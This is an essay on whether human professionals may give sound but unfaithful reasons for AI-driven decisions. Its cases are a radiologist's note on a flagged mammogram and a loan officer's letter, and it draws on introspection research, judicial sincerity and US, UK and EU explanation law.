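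In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. On average, memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

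People also cited influences that made no difference. Students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the extract, but 86% of the students who read the description said it increased the extract's impact. Students who read the extract without the description predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own responses, they mostly rely on common ideas about what causes such responses, as an outside observer would, so their explanations are right when those ideas are right.

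If so, the shoppers did much the same as Ana's radiologist. They had already made their judgment when somebody asked for a reason, and they then looked at the stockings until they found one.

Later studies of the position effect have had mixed results. According to Nakajima and colleagues, one team found it for athletic socks only when shoppers were under time pressure, and a study in Californian supermarkets found a preference for the middle of the shelf. In their own observations in Japan, people again favoured the right. Customers in a cafeteria took an average of about 66 pairs of chopsticks from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. These studies counted what people took and didn't ask them why, so they don't test whether people deny that position influenced them.

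The denials may also have been less mistaken than they seem. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and held off choosing until late in the row. If so, position mattered only because it determined the order in which they saw the stockings. A shopper who denied that position had swayed her may then have been right, as Newell and Shanks argued in 2014, though she would still have been wrong about the quality of the stockings.

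*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection is about the deciding itself. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs, hesitated and settled on the fourth, without knowing why the fourth seemed best. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't refute the first premise, because a patient who asks why her doctor decided on a biopsy is asking what caused the decision.

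A more serious limitation is that Nisbett and Wilson, as they acknowledge, picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their experiments therefore show that such mistakes happen, but not how often people make them in ordinary life.

### Defending a photograph one did not choose

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. The participants chose the face they found more attractive in each pair, and sometimes the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the one they had not chosen.

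Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter if those they later said they had suspected are included. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers found few differences between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how detailed, emotional or certain they were.

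This applies the check Wang suggested for experts, swapping the outcome, to people's own choices. The participants found reasons about as easily for the wrong photograph as for the right one, so readily giving a reason for a choice is poor evidence that the reason influenced it. But explanations of genuine choices could still be true. A man who says he chose a face for its smile may have done so, even though he would have sounded just as sure if he hadn't.

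Other experiments have produced the same effect with more important choices. In *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (2013), McLaughlin and Somerville had 100 people choose between pensions, and the participants detected at most about 37% of the swaps.

### Considered decisions by experts

A shopper comparing stockings has little at stake and no criteria to apply. A radiologist who measures a nodule, compares it with last year's scan and follows a guideline is in a much better position to say why she recommended a biopsy, because she took those steps consciously and some of them are on record. The chest radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed could say that a white dot had stopped abruptly from one slice to the next because they had just seen it happen.

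However, expertise doesn't protect people from influences they don't notice. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that judges released well-groomed defendants more often, and judges are unlikely to give grooming as the reason for a decision. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which concluded that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, even though most judges try to be impartial. Ankolekar (2026) describes a study in which incorrect AI suggestions pulled radiologists reading mammograms towards the wrong diagnosis, whatever their level of experience.

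So a modest form of the first premise is true. Experts sometimes misreport why they made a decision, probably most often when something influenced them that they didn't notice or wouldn't have approved of. None of this shows that the reasons they give for careful decisions are usually false.

The second premise, that it is reasonable to accept people's reasons, is weaker than it looks. Young (2022), summarizing research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, notes that judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision, while the public increasingly wants explanations from algorithms. The researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. But if we trust doctors' reasons because of a mistake, correcting it could as easily make us stricter with doctors as more lenient with algorithms. Either change would be consistent with the parity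 argument, which only requires the standards to be equal.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

The third premise is that no relevant difference separates people from machines. Peters (2022) disputes this in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*. He imagines a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. People will criticize her as inconsistent if her later decisions conflict with this explanation, so she has a motive to apply the standard she announced. Experience may well affect her next decision, even if it had nothing to do with the first. Peters calls this the regulative role of reasons.

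Later versions of the photograph experiment support him. When participants saw the same pairs again, those who had defended the wrong face tended to choose it. In a similar experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement and then received false feedback about their answer. Many accepted the feedback and still held the changed attitude a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

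These people became more predictable by acting in line with a mistaken explanation of their earlier choice. The explanation could become a reason for later choices, but not for the original one. In the recruiter's case, any benefit goes to future applicants, and the applicant she turned down still has a false account of why.

Peters also argues that people's stated reasons must be fairly reliable, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. The rarity of such accusations is weaker evidence than the experiments, because only someone who sees many decisions by the same person could notice an inconsistency, and a patient usually sees only one of a doctor's decisions.

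Still, a machine's verdicts lack even this connection to the reasons people give for them. Peters describes a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. Because ethnicity and age are correlated in the data, the explanation software reports that the system used age, and the report remains false until a programmer notices and corrects it. Likewise, writing "slight asymmetry" in Ana's report doesn't change how the system will flag scans the next morning.

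Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a note. A manager might cite a lack of money when rejecting a proposal, which is a good reason, but actually be worried about what the change would do to his own role. He would still say no if the money turned up, but an employee who believed him might spend months raising it.

### Explaining somebody else's verdict

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment were at least explaining their own choices, and could remember which pairs they had looked at and what they had thought of them. Ana's radiologist has no such memories of how the system reached its verdict. Nisbett and Wilson might reply that this matters little, because students who had never read about the messy crib described its effect much as those who had read about it did. In their view, people explaining their own decisions are often guessing, as an observer would.

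But such guesses are better when the guesser knows the kind of thing she is explaining. A radiologist who explains a colleague's reading has had similar training and has seen colleagues' mistakes over many years. She knows that people who have found one tumour are more likely to overlook a second. Ana knows less about radiology, but she knows what it is like to miss something when tired. Experience with human Go players and radiologists would not have led anyone to expect that KataGo would misjudge a ring of stones or that a network could identify a patient's race from an X-ray.

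In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that opaque AI systems are as transparent as people. His main objection is that people are opaque in a stable and uniform way, because the hidden parts of human decision-making evolved slowly and are much alike from one person to another. AI systems change quickly and differ widely. He writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas AI may be racist in new ways and hide it in new ways.

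Hill doesn't measure how uniform people are, and human prejudice has done a great deal of harm despite being predictable. His objection is also weaker for a single model that stays fixed while hospitals study it for years. He accepts that the difference might disappear if all opaque AI were of one kind, changed slowly and had a long record. But he gives a good reason to want more from a newly installed system than the explanations we accept from people.

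### The case for a double standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that machines should sometimes meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they hold that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. More transparency is feasible with machines because engineers can often inspect and alter a program's design, which nobody can do with a judge's brain. The people who design a program are also responsible for how it works.

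One example is the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. We could say that the plane's stability software pushed the nose down because it "believed" the nose was too high. We would accept a reason of this kind from a pilot, but it leaves out the design fault, which was that the software relied on a single sensor, and that sensor had failed.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every system has reasons that ordinary words can express. Suppose that a program decides whether a picture contains a dog, and that its answer depends heavily on the quantity

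x₁⁷ · 1/x₂³ · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this number. Anyone who reports that the program noticed the ears has supplied the concept of an ear herself.

A description of the design wouldn't help Ana much either. Access to the system is more useful because an engineer can test it by running it on Ana's scan a thousand times, with and without the asymmetry. The radiologist can see the scan for the first time only once, so a lack of evidence about her reasons is easier to excuse than a lack of evidence about the system's.

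Zerilli and colleagues say that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They didn't think this exception applied to explanations, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. But machines often can be more transparent in the sense that a proposed reason for their decision is easier to test.

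### The clinician as author

Someone could reply that all these differences concern the wrong decision. The system only flags a scan, and the radiologist decides what to do about it. Once she adopts the system's verdict, the verdict is hers too, so the reason she gives is her own and others can hold her to it.

If a doctor reports her decision as it happened, writing that the system flagged the scan and that she then found a slight asymmetry, she is explaining her own recommendation. She has whatever access people have to their own minds, and we have no more reason to doubt her than any other doctor. Her explanation is less convincing if she writes only "slight asymmetry". As Ankolekar points out, a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may be passing on its conclusion instead of an independent assessment.

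Suppose Ana's hospital does hold her to the reason in her report, the asymmetry. The following week she reads the scan of another woman, who has the same asymmetry but no flag. That reason would require her to recommend a biopsy for this woman, and for a great many healthy women. If she sends this woman home, as she probably should, then she recommends biopsies because of the flag, perhaps together with the asymmetry.

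The radiologist then goes on holiday, and a colleague takes over with the same system. It flags a scan very much like Ana's, but he ignores the asymmetry and writes "possible distortion". He isn't being inconsistent, because he never committed himself to anything about asymmetries. The system has treated the two women alike, but they have received different reasons, and neither reason would help the next patient predict whether the system will flag her. The radiologist's commitment binds only her, but every doctor in the department uses the same system.

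The hospital could itself commit to a rule that no woman has a biopsy unless a radiologist, looking at the flagged scan, finds a sign she can name. The sign would then affect the decision whoever was on duty. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the system flags 1,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer, and that radiologists find a sign in 60 of those 100 and in 270 of the other 900. The rule would cut the number of biopsies from 1,000 to 330, but 40 women with cancer would go without one. The hospital presumably wanted the system because it could detect cancers like these, which radiologists miss even on a second look. The rule would make the hospital's stated reasons true, but only by giving up some of the system's superhuman accuracy, and the signs still wouldn't explain the flags. If radiologists under this rule began to find a sign in almost every flagged scan, almost all the flagged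 women would still have biopsies, and little would change except the records.

### What parity supports

The parity argument does refute the demand that explanations be perfectly faithful. If only a complete and exact account of what produced a decision could count as a reason, no doctor or judge would ever have given a reason, so it would be arbitrary to require such an account from machines alone.

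But a doctor's explanation of her own decision usually has at least a loose connection to it. She remembers some of the steps she took, she may have to act on the same reason again, and her listeners have long experience of how people like her think. The insurer's statement about night driving has a different kind of support, because somebody can check it by running the model again. "Slight asymmetry", as an explanation of why the system flagged Ana's scan, has neither kind of support until somebody tests it. The fact that people misreport their own reasons doesn't settle whether a reason with no tested link to the system is acceptable. Someone could still argue that a good reason for the biopsy is enough, whatever produced the flag, but they would have to defend that claim even if people knew their own reasons perfectly.

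## What a duty to give reasons asks for

The duty to give reasons serves several purposes, and a sound reason that played no part in the decision serves some of those purposes better than others. A refused loan is a clearer example than Ana's biopsy, because a bank can impose its decision on the borrower, while Ana can always decline the biopsy.

Suppose Samir asks a bank for a loan to repair his roof. The bank uses a model that predicts defaults more accurately than its best underwriters, and it refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. Samir's is 11%. The loan officer has to explain the refusal, but the model gives her only the number. She sees in his file that debt payments take up 45% of his income, and writes to him that his debts are too high. People with such debts do default more often, so the reason is sound. But an engineer testing the model would have found that cutting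 his debt payments to 30% of his income lowered his predicted risk only to 10.5%. He was refused because money reached his account at irregular intervals. With regular deposits, the model would have put his risk at 6%.

### What the reasons are for

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases this right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. To advocate for themselves, people need to be able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, plan around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She thinks this interest is weighty wherever an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it.

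The most obvious purpose of giving reasons is to let the person contest the decision. Samir learns from the letter that the bank has counted a car loan he paid off last year. The bank corrects the file, his debt payments drop to 30% of his income, and the model rejects his application again. Suppose it rejected him because his deposits looked irregular, and they looked irregular only because the bank's software had failed to import some of them. He needed to contest that mistake, but the letter pointed him to his debts instead. He can still argue that a man with his debts is a good risk, but winning that argument won't get him the loan, because the refusal never depended on his debts.

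Vredenburgh thinks that people seldom need a decision-maker's motivating reasons to hold her to account. One of her examples is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Many claimants had seasonal work, so the system wrongly billed them for benefits they had received in months without pay. Once campaigners had publicized the method, claimants could challenge their bills without a detailed account of their own case. This seems right, but the claimants had learned the method the system actually used. Vredenburgh would accept a simplified and slightly inaccurate description of a decision rule, but not a false one, which she thinks is useless or harmful because people act on it and get no closer to what they want.

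A court or regulator reviewing the refusal might ask whether it was reasonable, and the debt payments help answer that. They don't show whether the bank decided lawfully, since the officer could have written the same letter if the model had penalized Samir for his ethnic background. Reviewers have other ways to check for discrimination. In hiring, US regulators do this partly by comparing groups, and they treat it as a warning sign if an employer hires members of one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest hiring rate. Vredenburgh notes that the employer has to justify its procedure only after such a pattern turns up.

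Having to give reasons can also improve a decision before anyone reads the reasons. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, argues that judges who must publish their grounds take more care over them, and that writing them down exposes mistakes. The model had scored Samir before the officer began her letter, so writing it could not improve the score. It might make the officer more careful if she had the power to approve him and would have done so had she found nothing wrong in his file. A duty to report the model's actual grounds would also give the bank an incentive to use a model whose grounds it could discover. The bank has no such incentive if it may send out plausible guesses.

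Frederick Schauer (1995) explains in *Giving Reasons* that reasons guide future conduct because they are normally more general than the decisions they support. By citing Samir's debts, the officer implies that debts at that level count against any applicant, which commits the bank, at least provisionally, to treating other applicants the same way. Schauer also sees this as a good argument for sometimes giving no reasons, because someone may be sure about a case but unsure about every principle that would cover it. But the officer's letter doesn't bind the model, just as the radiologist's report didn't bind the system that flagged Ana's scan. The model may well refuse Samir again even if he spends two years paying off his debts.

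According to Vredenburgh, applicants who want to plan ahead need to know what the lender's rule rewards and what generally causes people to repay their loans. They don't need the history of one decision. The letter to Samir fails even by this standard, because it misleads him about what the rule rewards.

Schauer and Schwartzman also see giving reasons as a form of respect, since it treats the other person as someone who can weigh them. An unfaithful but sound reason partly achieves this. Samir can understand and weigh it, and it bears on whether he should have the money. But he will assume it is why the bank turned him down. If the officer knows it isn't, she is merely managing him. If she doesn't know, she has tried to treat him with respect, but the bank has made it very hard for her to succeed.

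### Whether anyone has a right to an explanation

Some philosophers deny that people like Samir have a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to get what we want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would expose an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. In Samir's case, an audit of the imported deposits would have found the error and also helped other customers with the same problem who never complained.

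Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, criticize the argument from self-advocacy. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it tracks the truth and somebody can check it independently. They argue that in open-ended settings, where decision-makers must discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance, meeting both conditions makes decisions less accurate. This happens with human decision-makers, and they see a parallel in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation, and that where people are owed a detailed explanation, the reason is legality, fairness or trust.

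This objection is most serious for superhuman judgments. The bank could make its letters true by switching to a simple formula, but it might lose accuracy, as Ana's hospital would if it required a nameable sign before every biopsy. The size of the bank's loss depends on the model and the data, and may sometimes be very small.

Other philosophers accept the right but don't limit it to automated decisions. According to *Explanation and agency* (2022), we have a general moral right to an explanation when somebody makes a choice that significantly affects us and that we don't understand. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, think the debate about a right to explanation in European data protection law is misguided. They would first ask who has to justify what to whom, and then work out what sort of explanation is needed. A bank's directors, for instance, might have to justify their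 choice of model to a regulator, who would need quite different information than Samir would.

But even if Samir has no right to an explanation, the officer's letter is still a problem. Without that right, the bank could send him a refusal without reasons, or tell him how often the model's predictions come true, but it would not be entitled to give him a false account.

### Whether officials must believe their reasons

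Legal scholars have long argued about whether judges must believe the reasons they publish. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, says almost nobody argues against candour and that defining it is the harder problem. Schwartzman distinguishes candour from sincerity. A judge is sincere if she believes what she says and intends to say it. To be candid, in the most demanding sense, she must also disclose everything she considers relevant. Suppose a judge thinks either of two reasons would justify a ruling on its own, and publishes only the one her colleagues accept. She is sincere but not fully candid, and Schwartzman thinks she has done her duty.

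He argues that courts may use the power of the state only for reasons that the people subject to it can in principle understand and accept. No judge can be certain that her reasons are good enough, so the best she can do is publish reasons she believes are sufficient and let others criticize them.

The philosopher of law Martin Golding, whom Schwartzman quotes, disagrees about what this requires. Golding thinks it would be unfortunate if a judge did not believe the reasons she gave, but "irrelevant to the justifiability of the decision", which depends on how well she argued for it. Other critics raise practical objections, such as that judges who sit together may need to sign reasons they doubt to produce a single opinion, or that the public is more likely to comply with an unpopular judgment if the court isn't entirely open about it. Schwartzman answers that there is little evidence that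 sincere opinions harm courts.

Schwartzman has two replies to Golding. Judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons if they believe the reasons they give, and insincere reasons prevent the public from examining the actual grounds of a decision. The first reply works less well for the loan officer, because her beliefs about who will default are less reliable than the model's. The second is stronger, but it requires more than sincerity. Schwartzman says that people can impute reasons to a court that has given none, but their guesses may have nothing to do with the actual grounds. The loan officer is also guessing, though her guess is presented as the bank's official explanation. If she honestly believes that Samir's debts are enough to refuse him, she meets Schwartzman's definition of sincerity, but nobody can examine the actual grounds for the refusal.

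A judge who believes her reasons was often moved by them, so her sincerity is at least a rough guide to the grounds of her decision. When an officer explains a machine's judgment, her sincerity shows only what she thinks. So the argument from public scrutiny, the better of Schwartzman's two replies, supports a duty to give faithful reasons.

Many officers would not even be sincere in his sense. If the model had put Samir's risk at 5%, this officer would have approved him with the same debts. So she believes the debts count against him, but not that they were enough to refuse him. Ana's radiologist is in a similar position if she wouldn't have ordered a biopsy for the asymmetry alone.

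### Reasons that arrive after the decision

Courts that review public bodies have strict rules about reasons given late. These rules wouldn't bind Samir's bank, but they would apply if he had asked a government agency for the loan.

The leading American case is *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). A utility company's managers bought some of its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize the company. The SEC refused to let them convert this stock into shares of the new company on the same terms as other investors. It based the refusal on what it took to be the courts' established rules for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that these rules did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by appealing to the agency's special experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider this argument,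 because the SEC had not relied on it when it decided. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency itself relied on. The case went back to the SEC, which issued the same order, this time based on its experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld it.

The rule has exceptions. A court will uphold an unclear decision if it can reasonably work out how the agency reached it. It won't send a case back if the law required the same result, or if the agency would obviously decide the same way again. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court said that after losing in court an agency may explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, but may not present new reasons as an elaboration of the old ones.

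*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is closer to the problem of unfaithful reasons. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had approached other officials before persuading the Justice Department to request it. The Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question, but it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the voting-rights reason appeared "contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the requirement to give reasons is meant to produce genuine ones that courts and the public can scrutinize.

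Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, which is close to Golding's position. The majority kept its ruling narrow. Under that ruling, an official may have unstated motives alongside the reason he gives, and courts may normally look into his thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith.

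If a federal agency had sent Samir his letter, *Chenery* would stop its lawyers from changing the reason for the refusal in court from his debts to his deposits. But the officer wrote her guess at the time of the decision, so it isn't an after-the-fact reason in the ordinary sense. Samir would do better to argue that the agency's own file shows it refused him because of his score. *Department of Commerce* would help him less, because the stated reason doesn't match the decision but there is no sign that it was a pretext. American law developed these rules for officials who know their reasons and might hide them. It isn't clear what a court would do about an official who sincerely misreports the reasons for a machine's judgment.

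English courts have a similar rule. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a man had left Greece with his family and applied to the council for housing, saying that his wife's relatives had harassed them there. The council refused and gave its reasons in a letter, as it had a legal duty to do. It wrote that it was not satisfied the harassment had happened, and that he was therefore intentionally homeless. When he challenged the decision, the housing officer told the court that the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if the harassment had happened. The Court of Appeal refused to let this new reason replace the one in the letter and quashed the decision.

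Lord Justice Hutchison said that later evidence should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". A court may let an official correct a writing error, restore words left out by accident, or clarify an ambiguous phrase. In exceptional cases it may let the official add to the reasons. If courts accepted new reasons freely, officials could write careless letters and fix them only when someone sued. In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a judge explained that courts can be somewhat more flexible if no statute requires the reasons to come with the decision. They then consider whether the new reasons are consistent with the old ones, whether they were the actual reasons at the time, and whether someone may have composed them to win the case.

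Suppose an English public lender tests its model after Samir complains and discovers that the deposits mattered. Although this is the first faithful explanation anyone has given him, a court applying this rule would probably not let the lender use it to defend the refusal, because it contradicts the letter. The court would be right, since Samir never had a chance to answer it. He should get a new decision on the real ground, where he can point out that half of his deposits are missing.

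### Rules on automated decisions

US credit law deals with the loan officer's letter most directly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that he may ask for them. The regulation's official commentary requires these reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender cannot simply write that the applicant did not reach the required score. If the lender uses both a scoring system and human judgment, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. Samir failed the scoring stage, so the officer may not give a reason from her own reading of his file instead.

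One method the commentary suggests for finding the principal reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose Samir's model were a simple scorecard and gave him 30 points for his level of debt, 12 for the regularity of his deposits and 18 for the age of his accounts, while people who only just passed averaged 34, 27 and 25. He fell short by 4, 15 and 7 points, so the lender should name the deposits first and the age of the accounts second. More complicated models don't add up points like this, so lenders use software to estimate how much each factor contributed, and these estimates can be wrong too.

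The lender must name a factor that counted against the applicant even if he can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but does not have to explain why it counted. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. So US credit law requires reasons to be faithful, but they don't have to be convincing. If the officer guessed at the reasons, her letter would violate the regulation even if she wrote it in good faith, because the regulation excuses clerical and mechanical slips that occur despite proper procedures, but not guesses.

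In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible US agency, warned lenders in a circular that using algorithms too complex to understand did not excuse them from these duties. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, apparently including this circular. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its official commentary, which contain the requirement. A November 2025 proposal to narrow other parts of the regulation did not change the rules on reasons.

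The main authority in the European Union is the Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that rating. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every computational step would be sufficient. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the agency wants to protect a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

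The officer's letter fails this test because the bank did not refuse Samir on the principle she gave. A sentence saying that the bank would have approved him if his deposits had been regular might pass. But this right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and the bank may argue that a person made this one. In an earlier ruling, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So Samir would probably be covered if the officer always follows the score. Her letter makes this harder for him to see, because it reads as if she had judged his finances herself.

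The GDPR judgment does not depend on the AI Act, which the EU amended in 2026. In a separate bill from November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's article on automated decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an organization bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if a person made the final decision. The officer's letter would fail because it leaves out the model. The bank might instead write that the model estimated the applicant's risk at 11% and that the bank refuses everyone above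 8%. That would describe the system's role accurately, but it is unclear whether the "main elements" include the features behind the score.

This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the Commission's original draft did not postpone it by name. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the draft postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Samir probably couldn't rely on the right before December 2027. By then he may not need it, because a new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, entitles borrowers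 to an explanation of automated credit assessments, and Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends giving people several kinds of explanation. *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes a rationale explanation, which gives the reasons that led to a decision, from a safety and performance explanation, which covers matters such as the system's accuracy and reliability. The officer could honestly have given Samir the second kind, in effect a track-record reason, but she gave him what looked like a rationale.

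### What a doctor owes a patient

A doctor's duty to Ana has a different basis. The loan officer has to account for a decision the bank has made about Samir. The radiologist only recommends a biopsy, and Ana decides whether to have it. She may refuse for a bad reason or no reason. Before anybody acts, her doctor owes her the information she needs to make that choice.

The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, partly because she thought that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was severely injured. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended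 treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would. The duty does not apply in emergencies when the patient can't consent, or to information that would seriously damage the patient's health. Many American states use a similar test, while others ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

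By this standard, Ana needs to know how likely she is to have cancer, what the needle might do to her, and what could happen if she waited or had another scan first. The radiologist can tell her most of this without knowing what the system responded to. If 10% of the women it flags have cancer, that figure is more useful to Ana than any description of the computation. A track-record reason would not help Samir see what to contest or change, but it gives a patient much of the information she needs to consent.

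"Slight asymmetry" gives her very little of it. It contains no probability, and it leaves out that the radiologist saw nothing wrong until the system flagged the scan. Many patients would consider that important. Some would be more willing to have the biopsy if they knew that a very accurate system had recommended it, and some would want a second opinion. But Glenn Cohen, a professor of health law, argued in 2020 that existing American legal doctrine probably doesn't require doctors in general to tell patients that they used AI. Article 86 of the AI Act wouldn't help Ana either, because it covers listed uses such as credit and hiring, but not software that reads mammograms.

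Consent can also justify explanations outside medicine. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge argue that customers' consent to a company's use of their data should not count as complete when they agree to the terms, and that the company owes them an explanation whenever it later uses the data in new ways.

Doctors do sometimes make decisions that patients can't refuse. If a hospital uses a model to rank people for liver transplants, and a surgeon tells a man he is too low on the list, she is withholding something he needs rather than asking for his consent. Like Samir, he has an interest in contesting the decision, checking it and knowing what he could do to change it.

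## Whether good reasons are enough if the machine did not use them

A surgeon could defend a patient's low place on a transplant list without knowing how the model ranked him. She could tell him that the people above him are sicker and would gain more years from a new organ. Babic and colleagues think the hospital owes him this kind of defence. They write that what matters to people subject to such decisions is "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation". If they are right, a reconstructed reason need not reflect how the model reached its verdict, as long as it really justifies that verdict.

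### The case for justifying reasons alone

In their example, an algorithm has placed a man called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, somebody would have to consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many good years he would gain compared with the other patients. They might also insist that his race or religion must not count, whatever the consequences. People can do this moral reasoning about the queue without access to the algorithm.

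People who look for good reasons to support a machine's judgment may not find any. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 patients. White patients aged 51 to 60, all in poor health, fill the first 50 places, and Black patients aged 21 to 30, all in good health, fill the rest. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this outcome, though they allow that someone might try if a fair lottery had produced it. So a duty to justify requires more than a plausible story, which experts can nearly always supply.

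A justification can also come after the decision, and sometimes it has to. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and later finds that it refused Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule still justifies what the hospital did if the white patients were sicker, but it may not if staff were failing to recognize illness in Black patients. Nobody could have known which was the case before the results came in.

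Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal. When an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's ruling, it asks whether her stated reasons are sound. The appeal judges may suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, but they don't investigate her motives. They can also uphold her ruling on a ground she never mentioned, if they can establish it from the record. Under *Chenery*, courts reviewing agencies mostly cannot do this.

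The comparison fits a machine less well. A trial judge publishes her reasons and somebody else reviews them. The system that flagged Ana's scan gave none, so her radiologist both supplied the reasons and approved them. Babic and colleagues also admit that a court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Some causes spoil a decision however good the stated reasons are, and people can discover them only by investigating how the decision was made.

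Babic and colleagues give another example that raises the same difficulty, an otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm can destroy trust in it. But a doctor who justified each patient's place by need and expected benefit might never notice the rule about cars, because most places in the queue would still look reasonable. Babic and colleagues could reply that a justification may examine the process as well as the outcome, which they allow. Somebody would then have to know something about the reasons the algorithm actually uses, at least for the system as a whole.

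In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a scientist discovers a theory from how she justifies it, and held that only the justification bears on whether others should accept it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring regardless of the dream, because the structure accounted for the number of different compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms.

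Even if we say that the system discovered Ana's possible cancer and the radiologist then justified the biopsy, a justification that leaves out the system's flag rests only on the remaining evidence. The flag is itself evidence, and probably the best there is. Chemists could leave out Kekulé's dream without losing anything because it was not evidence for the benzene ring.

Hatherley and colleagues agree with Babic and colleagues that a good justification need not match the actual reasons for a decision. They concede that a heatmap can't justify a system's output, but they think it can give a doctor evidence for her own decision. It does this best alongside facts about the system, such as its accuracy, the data its developers used and the cases it tends to get wrong.

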